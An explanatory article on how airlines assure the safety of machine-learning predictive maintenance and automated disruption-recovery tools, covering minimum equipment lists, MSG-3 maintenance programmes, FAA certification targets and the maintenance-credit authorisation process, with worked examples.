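# Safety assurance of machine-learning predictive maintenance and automated disruption recovery in airlines

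## How airlines keep aircraft fit to fly and recover from disruption

Predictive maintenance uses an aircraft's own data to estimate which component will fail and roughly when, so that the airline can replace it at a convenient time. Disruption recovery rebuilds a schedule after weather, a breakdown or a crew shortage disrupts it. Airlines now use software for part of both jobs. A predictive maintenance model, usually built with machine learning, turns sensor records into warnings, and a recovery solver proposes which aircraft and crews should fly which flights. This software influences the decisions people on the ground make before departure, and those decisions determine whether a fit aircraft and a rested crew leave the gate. Engineers, regulators and suppliers disagree about how far an airline may rely on it. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who decides what on an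 ordinary day.

### One aircraft through a day

In an invented but ordinary case, a twin-engined airliner lands on the morning of 26 January with a fault message on its maintenance display. A valve that feeds hot air to the leading edge of the wing to keep ice off has failed to open. The captain writes the fault in the technical log. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may take off in that aircraft unless it has an approved minimum equipment list and the airline meets the conditions attached.

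When a mechanic at the gate finds a faulty valve, they call the maintenance control centre, where the airline's duty engineers track defects across the fleet. The engineers can order a repair on the spot, take the aircraft out of service, or defer the repair. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines deferral as permission to delay a repair and keep flying with a required item inoperative, on stated conditions. The engineers cannot grant a deferral on their own judgement. They check the airline's minimum equipment list (MEL), and if it has no entry for the valve, the valve has to work. Wings, engines, flaps and landing gear never appear on these lists.

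Each entry has a repair category that sets how long the airline may defer the repair. Category B allows three calendar days, C allows ten, D allows 120, and A allows the interval stated in the entry. Intervals in days exclude the day the fault is discovered, so a category C fault logged on 26 January must be repaired by midnight at the end of 5 February.

The FAA explains why such lists exist with the example of ice protection, which a flight does not need if it stays out of icing conditions. Suppose the list puts the valve in category C, on the condition that the aircraft avoids icing conditions. An "(M)" beside the entry means the airline must first carry out a maintenance procedure, in this case locking the valve shut, which is normally a mechanic's job. An "(O)" means an operations procedure is required, in this case planning a route that avoids icing conditions. The pilots or the dispatcher,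 the qualified planner who prepares the flight, do this. Once the mechanic has signed for the work, the dispatcher and the captain decide whether to go. US rules make them jointly responsible for releasing the flight, while in Europe the captain decides whether to accept an aircraft with deferred items.

When snow closes a runway at the airline's hub, the operations control centre reschedules the day's flights. Its controllers may delay a flight, cancel it or assign another aircraft to it, but they are not allowed to decide whether that aircraft is fit for the flight. Suppose they move the airliner with the locked valve from a Lisbon flight to an Oslo flight with ice in the forecast. This would break a condition of the aircraft's minimum equipment list, and the FAA treats an aircraft that breaks any such condition as not airworthy. Somebody has to notice before departure, whether the controller,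 an engineer in maintenance control, the dispatcher or, last of all, the captain.

For each aircraft type, the manufacturer proposes a master list, and a board of FAA specialists finalises it. The airline derives its own list, which may be stricter than the master but not laxer, and an FAA inspector assigned to the airline approves it. A fault that falls outside the list, or damage beyond what the manuals cover, goes to the engineering authority, meaning the airline's authorised engineers and, beyond them, the design approval holder, which for a new airliner is its manufacturer. All of this applies on the ground. Once the pilot applies power for take-off, the list no longer applies, and the captain handles any later failure using the procedures in the airline's manual.

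### Where the approved maintenance programme comes from

The minimum equipment list covers equipment that has already broken. The approved maintenance programme sets out the inspections meant to find problems earlier, and work on it begins well before the airline receives its first aircraft. According to the FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024), the manufacturer contributes its knowledge of the design, airlines contribute their knowledge of how aircraft wear in use, and regulators also take part. They follow a method called MSG-3, named after the third report of the Maintenance Steering Group of the US airlines' trade association.

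The manufacturer first lists the systems and components whose failure would matter. Working groups of engineers from airlines, the manufacturer and its suppliers then go through the list item by item, with regulators as advisers. The *International MRB/MTB Process Standard* (2022), issued by the IMRBPB, a policy board that includes the FAA, its European counterpart and other national authorities, recommends that at least three operators or their representatives support each group meeting. *Analysis of Regulatory Guidance for Health Monitoring* (Munns, Beard and colleagues, 2000), a study for NASA, reduces the groups' reasoning to four steps. The group states what the item is for, predicts how it could fail, sorts each failure by its consequences, and writes a task, with an interval, to deal with it. The task may be lubrication, an operational check, an inspection, an overhaul or replacement.

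The group first sorts failures into evident and hidden ones. Under the IMRBPB standard, a failure is evident only if it becomes apparent before the next flying day, normally within 24 hours. A valve that triggers a cockpit message when it sticks is an evident failure. A backup valve that is used only when the main one sticks can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. The group then separates failures that affect safety from those that only disrupt operations or cost money. Evident failures that affect safety go into category 5 and hidden ones into category 8, and an airline may not delete a task in either category from its maintenance programme.

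A steering committee, normally chaired by an airline representative, accepts the groups' proposals or sends them back. The manufacturer publishes the result as a report, and the regulator approves it. Each airline uses the report as a baseline for its own programme, fits the tasks into overnight checks and longer hangar visits, and submits the programme to its own authority.

Munns and colleagues found that such a programme combines different maintenance philosophies, which the industry adopted one after another. The oldest is scheduled replacement, or "hard time", in which mechanics replace a part after a fixed number of hours, flights or months, whatever its condition. This suits parts that wear out with age, but most aircraft components don't fail that way. Complex systems tend to fail often when new and then at random for the rest of their lives, so replacing a sound unit on schedule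 brings back the early failures and can lower reliability. Condition-based maintenance addresses this by having mechanics measure or test a part periodically and act only if the result is out of limits. For some components neither approach works, so airlines track failure rates across the fleet and intervene when the rate climbs.

Predictive maintenance goes a step beyond condition-based maintenance because the airline acts on a forecast, while the part is still within limits. Maintenance programme intervals are based on the experience of a whole fleet and change slowly, whereas a model's estimate applies to one part on one aircraft, such as a valve, and may change after every flight.

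### What the software adds

Suppose the airline had a predictive maintenance model for its anti-ice valves. During each flight, the aircraft records air pressure, temperature and valve position. It transmits some readings by radio, and the airline downloads the rest after landing. Software then reduces thousands of readings to a few informative numbers, called features. Useful features for a valve include how long it takes to open and the air pressure and temperature at that moment, because even a healthy valve opens more slowly when the pressure behind it is low.

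From here there are two common designs. The first produces an anomaly score. Engineers train the model on flights with healthy valves, so that it can estimate the opening time to expect under given conditions, and the score measures the gap:

anomaly score = (measured time − expected time) ÷ usual scatter

If the expected time is 4.0 seconds, the usual scatter is 0.3 seconds and the measured time is 5.2 seconds, the score is 4. That is a strong sign that something has changed, but it does not identify the cause or predict how long the valve will last. The second design estimates remaining useful life directly, for example 60 more flights, ideally with a range. It needs records of many valves that stayed in service until they failed, which airlines try hard to prevent.

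Either way, somebody has to choose a threshold. The airline might ask for an alert when the score exceeds 3 on three of the last five flights. A lower threshold would catch more failing valves and catch them earlier, but mechanics would also open up more healthy ones. When an alert is triggered, maintenance control receives it with a suggestion such as "inspect valve within ten days", but nobody has yet made an airworthiness determination.

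The approach is strong because it combines weak signs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, an undated trade-press survey, gives the example of a slight rise in engine vibration or a slow drift in hydraulic pressure. Neither would prompt action alone, but the pattern may justify an inspection when compared with the history of similar aircraft. The survey also describes airlines replacing parts based on their actual condition "instead of strictly following fixed maintenance intervals". However, if the interval belongs to a task in the approved maintenance programme, the airline needs maintenance credit before it can depart from that interval, and having a model does not by itself provide that credit.

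Safran, the French maker of engines and landing gear, launched FleetLife at an industry conference in Dublin. The service analyses operating data to find equipment that needs attention. According to *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft*, an undated news report in Military & Aerospace Electronics, Safran claims to have monitored more than 600,000 flights over two years at ten airlines flying the Airbus A380, A350 and A320neo. Avianca and SAS gave feedback during development. French Bee and Air Caraïbes, which share an owner, have signed a multiyear contract for Safran's specialists to monitor the landing gear of their 13 A350s and recommend maintenance.

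Safran lists three benefits, which AviationPros reproduces: better planning, less unscheduled maintenance and more aircraft available to fly. The airlines' parent company adds safety as an ambition. Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that the announcement gave no figures for reduced delays or downtime. The count of 600,000 flights measures how much data the service has processed, so it helps little with the safety question. Judging how well FleetLife detects trouble would require the number of failures on those flights, how many of them came after an alert, and how many alerts led mechanics to a part with nothing wrong with it.

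A recovery solver takes as input the disrupted schedule, the positions of aircraft, crews and passengers, and the rules that apply to them. It then searches for new assignments that keep delay and cost low. Staff in the operations control centre accept, edit or reject the plan, unless the airline has automated some or all of that step.

There is less public evidence on machine-learning tools for disruption recovery than on those for maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that airlines use machine learning to find patterns in operational data and recommend schedule adjustments, but it does not name any of these airlines.

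### What certification asks of a system

For equipment on board, aviation has a long-established way of saying how safe is safe enough. A manufacturer lists every failure condition its systems could produce, meaning every state with an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, and grades each by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these classes and targets for large airliners:

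| Class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No target |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the pilots | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
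| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure means once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 3,000 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would take about 95 years to accumulate that many, so manufacturers have to show compliance by analysing the design rather than by waiting for service records. They must also show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, so a design that meets them may still need other evidence.

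Maintenance affects the safety calculations through hidden failures. One way to show the FAA that a dangerous failure will not stay hidden too long is to keep its failure rate, multiplied by the time it can go unnoticed, at or below 1/1000. Suppose the backup valve fails undetected at a rate of one in a million flight hours. Checking it every 1,000 hours keeps the chance that it has already failed at or below one in a thousand. If a catastrophe also requires the main valve to fail, again at one in a million per hour, the combined probability is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Extending the check interval to 2,000 hours doubles that probability. A seemingly routine inspection may therefore be necessary to meet a failure probability in the certification file, and some mandatory maintenance tasks do come from the safety calculations.

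These rules cover equipment installed on the aircraft, so the table has no target for a predictive maintenance model on an airline's server or a recovery solver in its control centre. These systems affect the argument indirectly, when their output leads someone to skip, delay or misjudge a task that the calculation depends on.

Safety assurance of such software requires more than high average accuracy. If a valve fails on one flight in 10,000, a model that never raises an alert is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Because nobody can test every state of a complex system, developers also do what the FAA calls development assurance before the system enters service. This is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work is more rigorous when the possible effects of an error are more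 severe.

When a safety case depends on people responding to a warning, the FAA requires the manufacturer to verify that the sensors and logic detect the situation in every relevant flight phase and environment, that people will recognise the warning, and that they can reasonably be expected to do what it calls for in time. For a predictive maintenance model, this means asking which kinds of failure it detects, how much notice it gives, what happens to its output when a sensor drops out, and whether the engineer on the night shift can act on the alert. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on maintenance errors, so a manufacturer cannot simply assume in its calculations that an engineer will catch 99 per cent of the bad cases.

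Assurance continues after the system enters service. US airlines must run a safety management system, in which "safety assurance" is the FAA's term for the processes an airline uses to monitor its own safety performance. For a predictive maintenance model, these would include counting the failures it missed.

### Two routes to harm

A model or solver can hurt people only through a maintenance action or a departure, and this can happen in two main ways. Both follow from how the rules fit together and are not reconstructions of particular accidents.

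The first begins with a fault that the airline misses or mishandles. A valve deteriorates in a way the training data didn't include, so its score stays low and no alert appears. If the scheduled inspection is still in place, the mechanic may find the problem there, and the airline is no worse off than it was without the model. The danger is greater when the airline has relied on the model to lengthen the interval between inspections or drop them, or when mechanics look less carefully because there was no alert. Even when an alert does appear, an engineer can dismiss it as another false alarm or replace the sensor when the valve is at fault. A single failure still should not be catastrophic, because there is a backup valve. Hidden failures matter because they remove that backup without anyone knowing.

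False alerts also carry a risk, though a smaller one. A mechanic who responds to one disturbs a working system and may fit a new part, and new parts are prone to early failure.

The second route is through the recovery plan. The solver might assign the airliner with the locked valve to Oslo because its copy of the deferral records is an hour old, or because somebody entered the category and deadline but omitted the condition about ice. The plan might also leave the aircraft overnight on 5 February at an airport with no spare valve and no mechanic qualified to fit one, and the permission to fly would expire there. It could schedule a pilot past the legal duty limit, or within the limit but at the end of a night in which nobody could have slept. Dispatchers and captains check the plan before departure, as they did on the morning of the 26th, but in a disruption they have many more changed flights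 to check and less time for each.

Under the minimum equipment list, an item is inoperative when it no longer does its job or does not consistently work within its approved limits. A valve that a model predicts will fail in 60 flights still works within those limits, so the alert does not create a deferral, set a repair deadline or place conditions on the aircraft's route. A recovery solver that uses only the deferral records would treat the aircraft as fully serviceable and could send it to an airport with no spare valve.

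## The case for predictions as advice only

An airline is not obliged to act on an alert from a predictive maintenance model, and there is a good case for keeping these alerts as advice only. Mechanics still carry out every task in the approved maintenance programme on time, whatever the model predicts. If the model misses a failing valve, the aircraft is as safe as it was before the airline bought the software, because every check that might have found the fault still takes place. When the model correctly predicts the failure, the airline can choose when to replace the valve. The airline does not need to know how many failures the model catches, because no safety calculation depends on that number.

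Early warning may also make flying slightly safer. In *Smart Use Of Technology To Reduce Maintenance Cost*, a presentation on easyJet's programme, Sidhu describes having fewer unexpected faults at risky times, such as the first wave of morning departures, as a safety benefit. A mechanic who replaces a part overnight, with the right spare to hand, works under less pressure than one who discovers the fault at the gate.

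Sidhu gives an example from one Airbus, registered G-EZAJ. On 14 September its data crossed the model's threshold for an actuator on an engine's low-pressure fuel valve. Repeated crossings produced an alert on 22 September, and engineers replaced the suspect valve on 10 October, a convenient date. The readings returned to normal at once. The aircraft had displayed no fault. According to easyJet's records, 78 per cent of failures of this component put an aircraft out of service for more than three hours.

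Much of the industry uses predictions only as advice. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, writes that most health-monitoring functions were introduced on airliners because they save money. Most have no effect on safety, so developers could introduce them without much regard to regulation. Meissner, Wicke and Wende, in *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, a review from the German Aerospace Center, quote earlier research that describes current practice as "an additional monitoring activity". easyJet presents its programme as a way to replace parts early, during routine maintenance. It uses Airbus software, which has some 40 customers with around 1,500 aircraft, according to Airbus' *Keeping the fleet flying* (2024). Sidhu, however, raises the possibility that prediction will go beyond advice and lead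 to a review of MSG-3, the method behind maintenance programmes, and so to fewer required tasks.

### Which outputs the FAA leaves alone

Under the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), an airline needs authorisation to use aircraft health data to make airworthiness determinations or adjust its maintenance programme. It does not need authorisation to use the data for "self-induced tasks that have no influence on airworthiness", meaning extra tasks the airline sets itself.

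The FAA uses a brake as an example of an airline setting its own alert level. If the design approval holder has set an alert at 2 per cent wear remaining, an airline may choose to remove the brake at 5 per cent, because a less worn brake costs less to overhaul. In the FAA's view, such an economic alert is not necessarily a fault until somebody starts corrective work.

The brake is an easy case because the airline only acts sooner and the approved limit still applies. Other cases are less clear. The FAA defines a system "certified for credit" as one with design approval that "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance practice, and a model that prompts an extra inspection plainly adds to that practice. The brake example suggests that the FAA does not intend to regulate every addition, but its guidance does not specify which additions it does regulate.

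A predictive maintenance programme that makes flying safer has some influence on airworthiness, so an airline that treats predictions as advice cannot claim both a safety benefit and no influence. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the model's output may add maintenance work or bring it forward, but never reduce or delay it.

An airline can test whether an output meets that standard by asking what its staff would have done without it. In the anti-ice valve example, suppose a pilot reports that the valve seems slow to open, and the duty engineer sees a low anomaly score and closes the report without sending a mechanic. The score has helped decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly, even though nobody has altered the maintenance programme. The FAA gives a similar case, using health data to verify that a system works instead of accessing the component and testing it, as an example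 of an airworthiness determination.

The influence therefore depends on how people use the output, even if the supplier labels the product "advisory". Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* advertises early warnings and, on select fleets, inspections based on condition instead of fixed intervals. The FAA expects staff in an authorised programme to know whether they are using data for credit. A purely advisory programme needs no authorisation, so nobody has to show the FAA that its engineers understand the difference. An airline could check by sampling closed defect reports and counting those in which an engineer cited the absence of an alert as a reason for doing less.

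### What advisory programmes have achieved

easyJet has published a long run of results. MRO Management's *PAM Dublin 2025* (2025), a report from an industry conference, gives the airline's own count for January 2019 to September 2025: 1,343 cancellations, 171 major delays and 662 minor delays avoided. That is about 17 cancellations a month. Airbus gives higher figures for the summer of 2024, with 44 cancellations avoided in July and 35 in August.

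Nobody can observe an avoided cancellation, so someone has to judge that the part would have failed before its next planned replacement and that the failure would have cancelled a flight. Neither Airbus nor MRO Management explains how easyJet made that judgement, and the totals are hard to reconcile. Sidhu, presenting data from August 2022, claimed "hundreds of major delays" avoided since the programme began, while the later count has only 171 since 2019. Earlier years or a change of definition may explain part of the gap. Avoided cancellations also outnumber avoided delays, which is odd because a technical fault more often delays a flight than cancels it.

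Suppliers' figures leave out even more. In *GE Aerospace’s Flight Path to the Future*, Express Computer's interview with a manager at the engine maker, GE claims one-third fewer unscheduled engine removals, a 45 per cent improvement in detection and half as many false alerts, but gives no baseline or method for any of these. Boeing advertises a 64 per cent reduction in average delay time.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that Delta's maintenance cancellations fell from 5,600 in 2010 to 55 in 2018, and credits a system that analyses engine data. Such a system cannot prevent cancellations caused by brakes or doors, so much of the fall must have other causes. At easyJet, technical delays were already falling before its long-term partnership with Airbus. When the airline announced the partnership, it reported a rate of 10 per 1,000 flights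 in 2010 and just over three on its newest aircraft.

The consultancy BCG found that maintenance-related cancellations per 1,000 departures have risen two- to threefold since the start of the pandemic. The rise might have been steeper without prediction, so this finding does not refute the airlines' claims. But a count of avoided cancellations is not evidence that the total has fallen.

A fairer test would compare similar aircraft, with and without the model, over the same months. easyJet may have been able to do this. In 2018 it began fitting aircraft with a data unit that raised the number of recorded parameters from about 390 to as many as 24,000. It paused the work during the pandemic, so for a time some aircraft had the unit and others did not. Sidhu does not report a comparison between them.

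Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice write in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* that companies often measure alert performance "prematurely or not at all". They propose ranking alerts by how often customers act on them. Boeing would then calculate precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of failures that the alerts catch) only for the worst performers. This is an easy way to find alerts that annoy customers. However, an alert that is usually right but misses most failures would rank well, because the ranking counts only alerts that customers receive. Airlines have little reason to count the missed failures when predictions are only advice, but they would need the number if they later asked for maintenance credit.

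### Removing parts that work

Predictions used only as advice can still cause harm, because mechanics who respond to a false alert may damage a working system or reassemble it badly.

Workshops have long measured needless removals by the rate of "no fault found" events, which Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, defines as those in which a maintainer checks a reported fault and cannot find it. At an industry meeting in September 1995 that Hardeman covered for the trade press, British Airways put its rate at 38 per cent for electronic units removed because of apparent defects, at a cost of £34 million a year. Thai Airways quoted more than 50 per cent. Aircraft IT MRO (2020) gives lower rates of around 15 per cent across all workshops and up to 20 per cent for certain electronic equipment. These rates are for removals in general, not for those prompted by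 a model.

Sidhu reports a no-fault-found rate "5% lower" for removals prompted by a model than for removals after a fault. He does not specify whether this means five percentage points or 5 per cent of the rate for removals after a fault. If that rate were 15 per cent, the rate for model-prompted removals would be 10 per cent on the first reading and 14.25 per cent on the second. easyJet had made 1,964 interventions with 13 models. If all of them had been removals, about 196 sound parts would have been taken off on the first reading and about 280 on the second.

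Removing a part can harm it as well as the aircraft. *Many Avionics Failures are Caused by Tolerance Irregularities in Mechanical Interfaces* (1986) describes how suspect electronic units are handled roughly on the way to and from the test bench, where technicians usually find no failure.

When a removed unit passes its test, mechanics may also have replaced the wrong part. Lectromec's *Aircraft EWIS failure trends* describes a common sequence with wiring faults. Mechanics replace the electronic unit, the system passes a check and the aircraft returns to service. The workshop finds nothing wrong with the unit and puts it back into stock. Somebody examines the wiring only later and finds the original fault. A model that attributes a strange reading to the valve could start the same sequence.

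The reply is that a correct alert adds no work, because mechanics would have had to replace the failing part anyway, probably in more of a hurry. Only needless removals add exposure, and if easyJet's figure is right, prediction produces proportionally fewer of them than ordinary fault-finding. That is reasonable, but a model with a lower rate of needless removals can still increase their total by adding removals that nobody would otherwise have made. The FAA does not think it feasible to put probabilities on maintenance errors, so an airline cannot calculate the added risk in advance. It can, however, count the defects that crews report in the first flights after each intervention and compare that count with the one for undisturbed aircraft.

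### Checking less when no alert appears

A mechanic who knows that software monitors the valve after every flight may inspect it less carefully, even though the task card has not changed.

A made-up example shows roughly how much this would matter. Suppose 1,000 valves deteriorate and the scheduled checks miss 20 per cent, so that 200 fail in service. The airline then adds a model that gives alerts for 400 of the 1,000, and mechanics replace those. If the checks still miss 20 per cent of the other 600, only 120 fail. But if mechanics become less careful and miss one in three, 200 fail, as many as before the airline added the model. If they miss more than that, the airline is worse off with the model than without it. The calculation also assumes that mechanics find these 600 valves as easily as the rest, which may be optimistic, since a fault that barely shows in the data may also be hard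 to see in the hangar.

The absence of an alert may not mean that a part is in good condition. Sindewald and colleagues describe a valve on the Boeing 737 MAX that regulates the air used to cool hot air taken from the engine. Boeing built an alert for the valve's main failure, a torn seal. The supplier then modified the valve to prevent most such tears. This made the alert obsolete on modified valves, and Boeing is suppressing it for airlines that report the change. The modified valve fails in ways that engineers understand less well, and airlines are now asking for a new alert. Until they get one, they cannot infer a modified valve's condition from the lack of an alert.

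Defenders of advisory use answer that a mechanic who signs for an inspection is responsible for doing it, even when a model is used. The FAA also forbids airlines to substitute health data for a required inspection item, a job important enough to need a separate inspection. These rules prevent an airline from openly dropping a check, but they cannot ensure that mechanics inspect as carefully as before. Experiments on how people behave alongside automation are a better guide to whether they will. An airline could reduce the temptation to inspect less carefully by withholding the model's output until mechanics have recorded their findings.

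### Alerts that nobody acts on

Before the airline had a model, it did not know that the valve was deteriorating. If the valve fails in flight after an alert, investigators will ask why the aircraft was still flying with it.

easyJet's way of avoiding needless removals makes this more pressing. According to Sidhu, the airline always sets its alert threshold above the level at which a workshop test would find a fault. If "above" means further from healthy, as the purpose suggests, a part that triggers an alert should already be bad enough to fail its test. G-EZAJ went 18 days between the alert and the repair. That may have been perfectly safe, but somebody had to judge that it was.

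Legally, an alert is not a defect while the part stays within its approved limits. This means airlines do not have to ground aircraft because of an alert from an unproven model. It also avoids penalising them for monitoring more closely than the rules require, which would give them a reason to stop. However, the alert's legal status does not affect whether the valve will fail.

Sindewald and colleagues treat a high rate of rejected or expired alerts as a sign of a poor alert, but warn that missing data or a shortage of spares can produce the same pattern. They also warn that keeping obsolete alerts leads to fatigue and distrust among the people who receive them. An expired alert may therefore mean that an engineer judged it wrong, that the spare part was out of stock, or that nobody read it.

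A practical remedy is for a named engineer to record a decision on every alert: replace the part, inspect it, or watch it until a stated date. As a model for the last option, NBAA, the US business aviation association, quotes one account of a system in which dispatchers apply operating limits or closer monitoring until the problem is resolved. Recording decisions makes the programme safer, but the airline needs enough engineers to decide on every alert. In 2025 easyJet had 22 models in use and another 60 in calibration.

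## The case for letting health data replace inspections

An airline that treats predictions only as advice pays for the model and still pays for every inspection. Advocates of maintenance credit think the airline should be able to drop some inspections, or do them less often, where health data show a part's condition at least as well as an inspection would. They point out that inspections are also imperfect, because a mechanic sees the part only at fixed intervals, may miss a defect, and may damage something while getting to it. Health data arrive after every flight and can be collected without opening a panel.

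IATA, the international airline trade association, argues that data from aircraft and fleets can identify what maintenance an aircraft needs. The Airbus engineers Gros, Rolland and colleagues want airlines to do maintenance "when it is most pertinent", based on each aircraft's use and health. They want the models to be accurate enough to qualify for maintenance credit. Cranfield University's *An updated integrated vehicle health management (IVHM) value proposition* lists fewer flights under operating restrictions and a larger safety margin among the benefits.

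Rajamani also makes a historical argument. He cites research from 1978 on the Douglas DC-8, which needed 4 million working hours for a major structural inspection. The Boeing 747, which could seat twice as many passengers, needed 66,000 for a similar one. He attributes much of the reduction to the first industry-wide method for choosing maintenance tasks, the forerunner of MSG-3, and sees health monitoring as the next such step. The comparison shows that airlines once did much unnecessary inspection. It is weaker evidence that data can replace today's inspections, because these are the ones that were kept after tasks were selected this way.

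Meissner and colleagues reproduce a 2018 Airbus figure according to which nine in ten scheduled maintenance checks find nothing. Some of those checks are still worth doing because they confirm that a backup works. Sensors also need maintenance. According to the *Strategic action plan for future CBM adoption* (2022) from ReMAP, a European research project, the industry does not yet consider wireless sensors a reasonable solution for aircraft. They would be most useful in remote places such as the wing tips, where mechanics would struggle to change the batteries.

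### How much a monitor has to catch

Rajamani explains maintenance credit with the example of debris in engine oil. A bearing that is breaking up sheds metal particles. Magnetic plugs in the oil lines catch some of them, and a mechanic examines the plugs every 100 flight hours. Suppose the engine maker adds a sensor that measures the debris continuously and sends an alert when it exceeds a set amount. The maker then determines that the mechanic can examine the plugs every 500 hours instead of every 100.

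Rajamani does not calculate how this affects safety, but a made-up example shows what the effect depends on. Suppose a bearing fails 300 hours after the first visible debris, and each inspection misses a failing bearing one time in five. With inspections every 100 hours, mechanics get three chances to find it. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of failing bearings go undetected.

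With inspections every 500 hours, only 60 per cent of failing bearings get an inspection in time, and mechanics miss a fifth of those. Inspections alone would therefore let 52 per cent through. If the sensor catches 95 per cent of failing bearings, 2.6 per cent (5 per cent of 52 per cent) will get past both checks, three times as many as under the old schedule. To match the old schedule, the sensor would have to catch about 98.5 per cent.

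An advocate could fairly object that the three inspections may not be independent. If a bearing sheds its debris where the plugs don't catch it, all three will miss it. In the extreme case, they all miss the same 20 per cent of failing bearings, and a sensor that catches 95 per cent is a large improvement. So the case for credit depends on how good the inspections are, which airlines seldom measure, and on how fast the part fails. It also depends on showing that the sensor catches 98.5 per cent of failures, which is hard because the failures are so rare.

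### What the FAA asks for

The FAA's 2022 circular on aircraft health management, AC 43-218, describes a way to obtain maintenance credit. It covers the whole process, from the sensor on the aircraft to the decision on the ground. The circular is guidance, so an airline may propose another way of complying with the regulations.

The design approval holder first classifies the root system, the FAA's term for the aircraft system that the monitoring is meant to benefit, by what happens if that system's function fails. This classification determines how reliable the data transmission must be, how well the airline must protect the data, and what standard the analysis must meet. If the monitoring fulfils a regulatory requirement, such as an airworthiness directive or an inspection that the certification calculations depend on, the classification defaults to "Critical". Monitoring that replaced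 a mandatory 1,000-hour check on a backup valve would fall into this class, even if the check seemed minor.

Next, the monitoring system needs design approval, which makes it "certified for credit". The airline has to cite the document that records this approval, such as a manufacturer's service bulletin. An airline that buys a model from a software company therefore cannot earn credit for it just by showing that the model has worked well.

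The FAA circular defines an airworthiness determination as one that uses the monitoring data, or a status on a display, as the "sole source", and it requires the person making it to hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Someone who uses the same data to lengthen an inspection interval for the whole fleet may need only training. The FAA's reason is that the airline makes such changes under its own operating certificate. Even so, this seems the wrong way round, because the fleet-wide decision affects more aircraft.

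For either use, an airline needs an authorisation called D302 and must notify the FAA at least 90 days before starting. The main condition, quoted in AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs*, is that the airline has written procedures for using the data in "airworthiness decisions" and for changing intervals or scope. The airline must also identify the fleet, name the department responsible, train everyone involved and keep the data available to the FAA and accident investigators. It may hire a contractor to run the programme but remains responsible for it.

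Several of the conditions address what happens when the chain breaks:

- The computers on the ground should be as accurate and trustworthy as the rest of the chain, because people use their output to decide whether to intervene. Most are ordinary commercial machines, and the design approval holder may set a minimum standard for them.
- The airline should detect missing data as early as possible. It may then have to fall back on the manual task.
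- The bar on replacing required inspection items still applies under D302.
- Airlines should track parts that mechanics can swap between monitored and unmonitored aircraft.

For the fallback to work, an airline that has dropped an inspection must still have people who can do it, with the tools and the time. If a ground server fails, the whole fleet may need manual checks on the same night.

The FAA also wants operators to record failures of the monitoring system. Large airlines connect the monitoring programme to the surveillance system they already run. Operators without a surveillance system should report any fault that the monitoring system was certified to detect but missed, and any detection that the workshop could not confirm. However, the circular sets no limit on the number of missed faults.

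### From a tyre sensor to a released aircraft

The FAA's example of a root system is tyre pressure, which Labay had already used in *Integrated Aircraft Health Monitoring* (2018), a presentation for the agency. Neither source works through the example. In a hypothetical case, an airline's mechanics check tyre pressure with a hand gauge every night, and the airline wants to use sensors in the wheels instead.

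The manufacturer first considers what could happen if a soft tyre went unnoticed. The tyre might overheat and burst during take-off, throwing debris at the aircraft, so the manufacturer classifies the root system based on that hazard. A cold tyre's normal pressure is 200 pounds per square inch (psi), and the manufacturer sets the alert level at 185 psi. It also specifies how often the sensor must take a reading, how old a reading may be, and what the airline must do if one is missing. The FAA approves the design. The airline adds the new check to its maintenance programme, trains its staff and obtains D302.

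One evening an aircraft lands and a wheel sensor measures 210 psi, which looks healthy. But braking has heated the gas in the tyre to 60°C, and hot gas exerts more pressure. The ground software converts the reading to its equivalent at 15°C:

cold pressure = (210 + 14.7) × 288 ÷ 333 − 14.7 ≈ 180 psi

Here 14.7 is atmospheric pressure, which a tyre gauge reading excludes, and 288 and 333 are the two temperatures in kelvins. The tyre is 10 per cent low and below the alert level, so a mechanic goes out to it with the manual. For the other wheels, the display shows cold pressures between 198 and 201 psi. A certificated mechanic decides from that display alone that those tyres are fit, and records the decision. The aircraft can leave once someone has dealt with the soft tyre and signed for the work.

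If the temperature reading had instead stuck at 15°C, the software would have left the figure at 210 and passed the soft tyre. An error on the ground can mislead the mechanic as badly as a broken pressure sensor, so the FAA wants the same integrity throughout the system. A display that showed yesterday's pressures without their date would be just as misleading. If a wheel sends no reading, the mechanic checks that tyre with the gauge.

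A mechanic checking a wheel with a gauge can also see a cut in the tread or fluid leaking from the brake, which the sensor does not detect. The airline may have other checks that cover these problems, but it has to confirm this before it drops the nightly visit.

### How monitoring enters a maintenance programme

D302 authorises one airline. The tasks come from the MSG-3 working groups, which until recently had no agreed way to choose monitoring in place of a task. In 2018 the policy board that oversees MSG-3 accepted a proposal, IP 180, to add a third level to the method. The first two levels lead to a conventional, or "classic", task. At the third, the working group asks whether monitoring could replace that task. Minutes of the IMRBPB (2022) annual meeting record a vote on including IP 180 in the next revision of MSG-3, and Rajamani confirms that the method now includes it.

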